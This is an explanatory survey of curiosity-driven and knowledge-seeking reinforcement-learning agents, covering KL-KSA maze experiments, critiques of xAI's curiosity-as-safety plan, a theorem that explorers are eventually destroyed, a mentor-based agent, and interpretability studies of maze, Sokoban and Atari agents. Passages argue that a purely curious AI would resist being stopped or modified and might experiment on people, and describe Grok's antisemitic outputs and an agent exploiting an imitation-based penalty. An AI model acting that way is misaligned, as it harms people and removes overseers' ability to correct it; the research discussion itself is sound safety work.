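*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses the divergence between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it. This has the same expected value as the first formula, so an agent that plans with either makes the same choices. The two can differ a lot for a single observation, though. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of world A, then sees something that leaves it undecided between A and B. Its entropy rises by 0.92 bits, so the first formula gives -0.92 bits, while the divergence gives 2.33 bits. Someone checking a log of rewards would need to know which formula was used before treating a negative value as a fault.

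In both formulas, the beliefs are about which world the agent is in, so KL-KSA, unlike the Dreamer agents, would stop watching a randomly moving wall once it knew how the wall moved.

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They report that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

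### Knowledge-seekers in a small maze

Aslanides and colleagues compared the agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square held a dispenser, which gave a reward with 75% probability whenever the agent stood on it. The agent could see only whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, so it couldn't recognise the dispenser by sight. The knowledge-seeking agents observed the rewards but did not aim to collect them. The researchers ran 50 simulations of each agent.

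In one version, the agents knew the whole maze except for the position of the dispenser, so they had nothing left to learn once they found it. KL-KSA then wandered at random, because all its options were equally worthless. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because it was the only remaining source of randomness, giving an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step. An observer would naturally mistake this for reward-seeking. Making the dispenser give a reward every time could distinguish the two, because a reward-seeking agent should then prefer it even more, while an entropy-seeking agent should lose interest.

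In the other version, the agents also had to learn the layout, and they kept a separate estimate for each square. KL-KSA now explored considerably more than the others. In an example run, it found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored it and kept exploring, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It also kept gaining information from squares it had already visited, because a visit without a reward doesn't prove that a square is empty. Under the estimates Aslanides and colleagues used, the agent is 67% sure that a square is empty after one unrewarded visit and 91% sure after nine.

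The two versions of KL-KSA used the same reward formula, but one wandered at random and the other explored systematically. To predict KL-KSA's behaviour, we therefore need to know which worlds it considers possible.

Aslanides and colleagues also describe a noisy television, a square that traps the entropy-seeking agents by producing random observations from a large enough set.

These experiments are a limited test of the theory. The agents planned only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each plan from 600 simulated futures. The reward for one of the entropy-seeking agents, −log ξ(e), had no upper limit, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary one to make its planning work. Its results may partly depend on that choice.

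### Knowledge that can't be faked

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained why a knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't tamper with its own inputs. Rewards are easy to fake, but the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial aim with this property. Knowledge-seeking also removes the usual conflict between exploring and collecting rewards, since the agent's only aim is to explore.

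This claim answered Muehlhauser's question about tampering and did not address whether the agent would be safe for people. The property could be a disadvantage for safety, because a goal-seeking agent may settle for false observations of success, while a knowledge-seeking agent has to keep acting on the real world to gain knowledge.

We can predict some things about such an agent from its aim alone. It won't watch noise for long once it understands the noise, and it won't deliberately enter a place where every action has the same result. Orseau also expected the 2013 agent to leave a source of information from time to time, explore elsewhere and come back later, though he said only that it "seems" it would do this, and he didn't predict when. To predict the next action, we would need the agent's beliefs about every world it still considers possible. The ideal agent considers infinitely many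 worlds, and even a practical version may have information that we don't.

### Would a curious AI spare people?

Elon Musk made a much stronger claim about safety when he launched his company xAI in July 2023. He said on Twitter Spaces, a live audio service, that an AI trying to understand the universe was the best idea he could come up with for AI safety, as Dezeen reported from Reuters. His reason, given in another Twitter Spaces remark quoted by Fortune (2023), was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. He also preferred curiosity to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

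The argument assumes that curiosity is the AI's final aim. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, an online forum post, points out that we most often value truth because it helps us achieve something else. An AI that studied people only for that reason would be seeking information instrumentally, and it could lose interest once it knew enough for its real purpose.

An AI whose final aim is to satisfy its curiosity could harm people even if it found them more interesting than planets, as Musk says they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that it learns 1 bit a day from a lifeless planet, 10 from a human society it leaves alone, and 15 from one on which it experiments. It would choose the experiments. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this objection, noting that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies.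 An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also find it more efficient to study a few thousand people closely and then run simulations.

Alexander also argues that interest runs out. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they moved on to other experiments. The theory of KL-KSA supports this objection, because information gain from any source shrinks as the agent learns about it. A defender of Musk could reply that people keep inventing things, so there would always be something new to learn from them. The theory partly supports this reply too, because an agent that plans far ahead has a reason not to destroy a source of information it hasn't finished with. But this would protect people only while they yielded more information than any other use the AI could make of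 the same resources. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

KL-KSA is a better answer to two of Alexander's other worries. He suggests that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex. The 2011 agent would have a reason to do this, but KL-KSA would not. He also imagines an AI that destroys the solar system to be certain of every fact about it. That is closer to what a prediction-seeking agent would do. Orseau warned Muehlhauser against confusing the two kinds of agent, and said that a knowledge-seeking agent would place no value on jumping into a trap where it could predict everything.

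These answers help only if someone can build an AI with exactly this aim. Alexander doubts that anyone can, because developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explored ruins and sent probes to distant moons would pass any test of curiosity. But it might be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because children would complicate matters.

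Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence of the same difficulty. After xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that instructions can have effects the developer didn't want. It's weak evidence about what a maximally curious AI would do, because nobody has shown that Grok was maximally curious.

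Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and order it to stop if it began to harm people. An AI whose only aim was curiosity would have no reason to obey an order to stop. By Ring and Orseau's argument, it would have a reason to resist, because an agent that has been modified or switched off can't go on learning.

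## A theorem on agents that explore enough to learn any environment

An agent with a reason to protect itself can still destroy itself by accident, because exploring is also how it finds out what is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually act well in any environment. They proved that, under one assumption about the environment, such an agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated, in their sense, if it no longer has any real chance of destroying itself, even if it tries.

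### Acting well in the end

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined two versions of the guarantee. Both compare the agent's value, V^π(h), with the optimal value, V\*(h), where h is everything that has happened so far and π is the agent's policy. V\*(h) is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point in the true environment. Both values are discounted averages of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

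An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap closes as the number of steps t grows:

V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0, with probability 1

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of all the gaps so far goes to zero:

(1/t) · Σ [ V\*(h_k) − V^π(h_k) ] → 0, with probability 1, where the sum runs from k = 1 to t

Either condition has to hold in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. Some of these environments have rules that change halfway through or never return to an earlier state.

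Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has two levers. The good lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the bad one with probability 1/3, so the optimal value is 2/3. The strong version requires the probability of pulling the bad lever to fall to zero, while the weak version requires only that the share of pulls spent on it fall to zero. An agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pulls it 20 times in the first million steps. On this machine it meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because the probability of pulling the bad lever returns to 1 at each of those steps. An agent that pulls the bad lever with probability 1/t at step t meets the strong condition, even though it pulls that lever about 14 times in the first million steps and never stops for good.

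Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can meet the strong condition in every computable environment unless it makes some of its choices at random. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) then found an agent that chooses at random and does meet the condition, called Inq, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted as it ages.

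The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because V\* is the highest value achievable from the agent's present position. Suppose an agent falls down a hole at step 10 and can earn nothing from then on. The optimal value and the agent's value are then both 0, so the agent counts as optimal. The 2019 paper gives the extreme example of an agent that kills itself on its first step, which is asymptotically optimal but "not very useful".

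Regret is a stricter measure, because it compares the agent's total reward with what was possible from the start. If the agent could have earned 0.75 per step by staying out of the hole, its regret grows by 0.75 at every step. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that their agent's regret grows more slowly than time, but they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Asymptotic optimality does not require this assumption.

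### Why there can be no last attempt

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever. Formally, the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, for example on every tenth step.

Under this No Heaven Assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event E stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause E with probability at least ε. This ε can be tiny, but it must be the same every time.

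To see why, suppose that an agent keeps coming back to a red button, has pressed it 50 times, and will never press it again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the 51st press brings maximal reward forever. Everything the agent experiences fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the 51st press. In the second environment, the optimal value is 1 whenever the agent is at the button, but the agent's own value stays below 1 because it never gets the permanent maximal reward. The gap doesn't close, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers the second environment because it is computable. The agent must therefore press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after every later press.

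Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to plans of any length and call the result the Try Everything Lemma. The agent has to keep pressing even if it thinks a reward on the 51st press is unlikely, because the guarantee must hold in unlikely environments too.

The rest of the proof is short. If some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε, and the agent carries it out n separate times, its chance of surviving is at most

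(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and n = 500, the chance of survival is 0.66%. With ε at one in a million, the chance falls to 1% after about 4.6 million attempts. The agent never stops trying, so its chance of survival goes to zero for any fixed ε.

If the danger itself fades, the agent may survive. For example, if successive attempts carry risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 1/2 chance of surviving all of them. Destruction then counts as inaccessible, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε.

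"Incapacitated" is therefore a strong word for some of the cases it covers, such as an agent whose surroundings become steadily safer. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself could do little else. As an example, they point out that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. They accept that the argument doesn't apply to a chess program, which can't destroy itself but isn't incapacitated. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers every event, so it holds under any definition.

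For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only dangers that the agent meets regularly, meaning on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. It applies, for example, if the agent comes to a cliff edge on 1% of its steps. If the agent comes to the edge only at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the result applies only to strongly asymptotically optimal agents.

### A forecast without a date

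Predicting what a curious agent will do usually requires knowing its reward formula, its history and the state of its forward model. This theorem requires knowing only that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and that its world has no heaven. Such an agent will eventually press any button it keeps coming across, whatever drives it to explore.

But we can't tell from the theorem when or how the forecast outcome will happen. An agent designed to do nothing risky for its first billion steps and behave like Inq afterwards would still be strongly asymptotically optimal, because the definition concerns only behaviour in the limit. For the same reason, no finite record of an agent's behaviour can show whether it has the guarantee. Someone has to prove it from the agent's design, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable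 environments. The theorem therefore describes ideal agents, and applies to real machines only as far as they approximate such agents.

To say anything about timing, we need to know how the agent decides when to explore. A simple rule, such as acting at random with probability 1/t at step t, does not explore enough in some environments. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at the open door is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1 over the agent's infinite life, so the agent may never learn what is behind the door.

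Inq and an earlier agent, BayesExp, instead explore when they expect to learn something. Both borrow the aim of KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent that maximises information gain. BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. At each step, it follows the most informative m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

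ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G }

where G is the information Inq expected to gain from that expedition when it began, and η is a constant. The first term limits the probabilities so that they can't add up to more than 1. Otherwise, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

At each step, Inq can choose a one-step expedition with a probability of up to 1/2, but a ten-step one with a probability of at most 1/1,100. Inq chooses again at each step, so to complete the ten-step expedition by exploring, it must choose it ten times in a row, which has a chance of at most 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁰. A disaster that depends on one long and unusual sequence of actions could therefore take far longer to happen than any machine will run, while a disaster one step away could happen almost at once.

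Both agents explore less over time because they start with finite uncertainty. Each useful expedition reduces it, so the expected gain goes to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it.

An agent using Thompson sampling, the method Leike and colleagues analysed, picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. This makes it explore without measuring information. If it gives some weight to a world where the hole contains treasure, it will eventually pick that world and jump in. *computational complexity of rl with traps*, an online forum post, describes an agent of this type as "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time".

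### The knowledge-seeker at the ledge

These results seem to conflict with Orseau and colleagues' proof that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. BayesExp and Inq explore by the same rule, yet according to the theorem they end up destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal with respect to reward, whereas Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017) states that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal with respect to information gain. KL-KSA therefore doesn't have to press the button a 51st time just because doing so might lead to heaven. The proof also can't simply replace reward with information, because an environment that can give maximal reward forever can't keep supplying information at a constant rate to an agent that has only a finite amount to learn.

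The other difference is how far ahead the agents look when they explore. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* defines KL-KSA as maximising the information it receives over its whole lifetime, while Inq maximises the information it gains during a single expedition.

Suppose each step along a ledge gives an agent 1 bit of information, while stepping off gives 3 bits and then no more. Inq's best one-step expedition is to step off. With η = 1, the setting in the 2019 experiments, Inq starts that expedition on the first step with probability 1/2. Its best ten-step expedition is to walk for nine steps and then step off, which gives 12 bits, compared with 10 for staying on the ledge. KL-KSA with 1,000 steps left in its lifetime would lose hundreds of bits by stepping off now, so it keeps walking. If the end of its lifetime keeps moving further away, it can keep delaying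 the step off.

This probably explains why KL-KSA avoids traps, but it also suggests a limit. Once the agent had learned almost all it could from the path, stepping off would be the most informative action, unless it had already worked out what lay below. KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken, so it may have worked this out by then. To avoid the ledge, it also has to suspect that the ledge is a trap.

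Agents that use the same measure of information can be much more or less reckless depending on how many future steps they count, so there is no contradiction.

### Stopping, or asking a mentor

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal. AIXI, which simply maximises expected reward under its beliefs, is one such agent, and it may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two levers and a discount factor of 0.9. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward.

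At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second lever already pays. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99% sure that the lever will never pay, and another try is worth at most 0.46, so it stops for good. If the lever starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will miss half the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues still consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop when exploring isn't worth the risk.

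Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person or an existing agent that people trust. At each step, Mentee hands control to the mentor with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) }

where the sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for m steps. If Mentee expects 2 bits from a single step and η is 0.1, this term adds 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability. The formula resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative actions, while Mentee considers what it would learn from the actions the mentor is likely to choose. It counts information about the mentor as well as about the environment. When the mentor isn't in control, Mentee maximises expected reward.

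Cohen and colleagues assume that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted and that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible. They then prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Either result would be easy to achieve alone. For example, an agent that always handed over control would match the mentor exactly.

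They tested Mentee in a maze like the one Aslanides and colleagues used, but with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start, and each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

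In the earlier tests, which had no traps, Inq did about as well as its competitors in a small maze and better than Thompson sampling in a larger one. Whether its curiosity was useful or disastrous depended on whether it could undo its mistakes.

The comparison didn't include an agent like AIXI, which maximises expected reward, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage comes from the mentor and how much from not exploring by itself. Such an agent would probably avoid unknown squares whenever it could, and might never find a dispenser. The agents began by treating empty space, wall, dispenser and trap as equally likely in each square, so an unknown square that isn't a wall has a one-in-three chance of being a trap. Even if every other outcome gave a reward of 1 per step, entering the square would give an average of −9.3 per step. Mentee can find a dispenser because the mentor leads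 it across squares it wouldn't risk entering alone.

### How much the theorem rules out

No one runs an agent forever, and the theorem puts no upper limit on how long an agent can survive, so it can't show that a particular agent is dangerous this year. The maze gives some evidence that the problem can arise quickly, but its designers made traps common and permanent.

The range of environments is also open to question. The proof relies on worlds where the 51st press of a button brings endless reward, and most people would dismiss such a world without testing it. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, although it bothered him that he would never know. He takes this as a sign that asymptotic optimality was never a sensible aim for him. On this reading, the theorem is an argument against wanting the guarantee,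 partly because the worlds it covers are so strange.

The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can rule out such worlds in advance. Much of reinforcement learning does this by assuming that an agent can get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumes away the danger that safe exploration is meant to address. Some earlier methods assume less and allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state, much as a person might try an unfamiliar dish they are confident isn't poisonous. The agent must then know enough about the world to recognise what is probably reversible, and it will never learn where the actions it rules out would lead.

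Mentee needs a mentor who won't cause the disaster in question. Cohen and colleagues reply that the mentor needn't be good at the task, only safe, though for flying or surgery that would probably still mean a pilot or a surgeon. They accept that blocking dangerous actions would be better if the mentor can recognise them as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, and so may not recognise it when the agent begins it.

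They also say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward, because it has drawn a wrong conclusion from what it has seen. The guarantee that Mentee will match the mentor wouldn't prevent this, because it compares the two from Mentee's current position, and a mentor in the same trap would do no better.

To save a mentor's time, a designer might replace the mentor with a model trained to imitate one. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) studies a related case, in which a reinforcement learning agent is penalised for departing from such a model. A Bayesian imitator is slow to rule out simple behaviours, even ones the mentor would never choose, and the agent can exploit this. When the paper tested this with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, the agent did exploit it, with results that were bad but "not catastrophic". The paper also proposes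 an alternative to Bayesian imitation that avoids the problem. Mentee doesn't have this weakness when it explores, as long as it hands control to the real mentor rather than to its own prediction of what the mentor would do.

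## Reading what a trained network knows: mazes, Sokoban and chess

Mentee's beliefs about the maze are a list of probabilities for each square, so researchers can easily check why it avoids an unknown square. A trained neural network has no such list, so they have to look for what it has learned in its weights or its activity. The activity is a large set of numbers that the network computes afresh at every step from its weights and whatever is on the screen.

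Much of this work concerns agents that learned from a task reward alone, with no curiosity bonus. One got 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, another earned points for pushing boxes onto targets, and the chess program AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself. These agents were hard to interpret even though their rewards stayed the same throughout training, which should make them easier to study than a curious agent.

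Researchers need separate evidence that a network contains a fact and that the agent acts on it. For example, a network that plays a racing game may register the colour of the sky without using it to steer.

### Two futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) asked what outcome an agent expects from an action. They argue that, in general, nobody can recover this from the agent's learned values after training, because a value is a sum of expected future rewards and different futures can have the same sum.

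Their example is a short branching path with no discounting. The agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going up twice or down twice gives a total reward of 2, while the mixed routes give 1. Once the agent has learned this, both first moves have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that value can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

This doesn't prove the paper's full claim that explanations of this kind are impossible after training. Someone with all the agent's values and a copy of the environment could run the agent and watch where it goes. But that shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it has learned to expect, for example if it had too little experience.

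Yau and colleagues show such a case in blackjack, where a player takes cards to get close to 21 without going over. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. It overestimated its chance of going over 21 if it took another card, so it stopped too early. Playing out more hands would show what happens after taking a card, but not the mistaken estimate that made the agent stop.

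Their solution is to record the agent's expectations while it learns. Alongside its Q-values, the agent keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. It updates both in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ · Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

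Here α sets the size of each update, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The update for H adds this table, which marks where the agent was, in place of the reward used in the update for Q.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent is in a corridor with no reward and expects to reach a door with a reward of 2 one step later. The map then contains 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the door. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the Q-value if Q and H both start at zero, because the two are equal at the start and every update changes them by the same amount.

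In a game where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different but equally good routes, which the Q-values alone could not have shown.

The agent never uses its belief map to choose actions, so editing the map would not change its behavior. The map is still a reliable explanation because it accounts exactly for the Q-values the agent acts on, but this is guaranteed only when the agent stores those values in a table. Even the taxi game has 500 states and six actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full map would need 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. Neural networks can approximate the map, but the match is no longer exact because they start from random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that a designer could then misread an agent's intention and make a harmful correction.

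### Bright spots on the screen

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's view of the game. One common method blurs one small part of the screen at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. The map is brightest where the change is largest.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

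A popular claim about *Breakout* is that a trained agent learned to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, which good players open so that the ball can hit the top layers. A saliency map suggested this because it was bright around the tunnel. If the claim is right, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this in ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game state. The tunnel became less bright on the map when they shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

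The brightness therefore depended at least partly on where the tunnel was on the screen. This undermines the evidence that the agent was aiming but doesn't rule out aiming, because the test measured the map, not where the ball went.

In saliency maps of an agent playing *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score display during play, counted it down, randomized it or repeatedly reset it to zero. The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The displayed score did affect how the agent played, but the researchers had to change the game to find this out, and the maps could not show how much the score mattered or why.

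They also thought that enemies looked brighter when close to the player. Across 1,000 frames, brightness had no substantial relationship to distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed it.

These tests covered two games and one type of agent, so they don't show that saliency maps always mislead. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them. For example, a saliency map of the skull-jumping agent would probably be bright around the skull whether danger or variety kept the skull novel, so we couldn't use the map to decide between the two explanations.

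### The cheese or the corner

An agent's behaviour in training may fit several goals, so even a complete record of it can't show which goal the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

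Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward in every training maze. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the agent might learn the wrong goal, but not whether it would.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network that was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right corner in others.

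The researchers first tried to predict the agent's choice without looking inside its network. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. It used only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the cheese to the fork both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length, so cheese that looked close attracted the agent more.

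They then looked at the network's activity about halfway through its layers, where it consists of 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, they saw high values follow the cheese when it moved.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they copied the activity of all 11 from one maze into another. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese. They must also carry some other information, because copying them changed some moves even when the cheese was in the same place.

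The researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer. A high value at one point in a channel often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. To measure the effect, they calculated a typical probability for each move along the direct path to a target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per move, an agent has a 2.6% chance of making ten moves in a row along the direct path, although it might still arrive after a detour.

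Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern they made for the corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. So a designer who can weaken a goal with an edit can't assume that reversing the edit will strengthen it.

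Changing the training levels can fix this kind of fault without anyone having to read the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example from *CoinRun*, a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained on these levels ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the researchers placed the coin at random in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied had also trained with some variation in the cheese's position and still often headed for the corner, so it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough.

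Training can also leave it unclear whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. Langosco and colleagues used a game in which the agent needed a key to open each chest but got a reward only for opening chests. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains which levels can distinguish the two goals. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect keys it can't use. Similarly, if everything an agent finds out also helps with its task, its behaviour can't show whether it values information for its own sake.

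### Plans in a Sokoban player

In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent that plays this game well had learned to plan, even though its designers gave it no forward model.

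They used probes to look for plans. Probes are small models that learn to read a chosen fact from a network's activity. For each square on the board, some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own route. The researchers took the correct answers from 3,000 recorded games and trained each probe on the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for the square.

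Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, whereas a large probe might have computed a plan itself from the positions of the boxes. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity. Those probes did far worse, so the network itself must have computed much of what the agent would do later.

The researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and another replaced it. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the routes became better predictions of what it then did.

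To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by changing the network's activity:

new activity = old activity + w

Here w is the list of 32 weights that the probe uses to recognise a particular answer. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route.

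When they changed the agent's own route in this way, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Changing the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. In the same test, random lists of weights succeeded in about 30% of cases, except for boxes in the last layer, where they succeeded in 4%. The lowest result, 56%, is less impressive than it sounds, because random changes to the same layer worked more than half as often.

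In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar agent, using difficult standard levels and trying to change individual moves.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy of reading (F1 score) | Edits that changed the action as intended | The same, in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
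| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An F1 score accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 100. The best case for a box counts an edit as successful if it works for any of the three other directions, because the agent often avoided moves that would obviously trap the box. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the activity it read rarely changed what the agent did. Judging by the probe's accuracy alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much that activity influenced the agent.

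Taufeeque and colleagues also explain why the agent often starts a level by moving around and returning to where it began, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. They concluded that it was gaining time to improve its plan. It had no curiosity bonus, though an observer might guess from this behavior that it did. The plan they read with their probes changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When they trained an agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty, it spent the same number of steps in loops but stood still for more of them.

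Delaying increases the expected reward in some levels. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a six-step delay loses 0.6, so the delay helps if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points. On average, six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a larger effect in levels that needed longer solutions.

### Reading the plan without a probe

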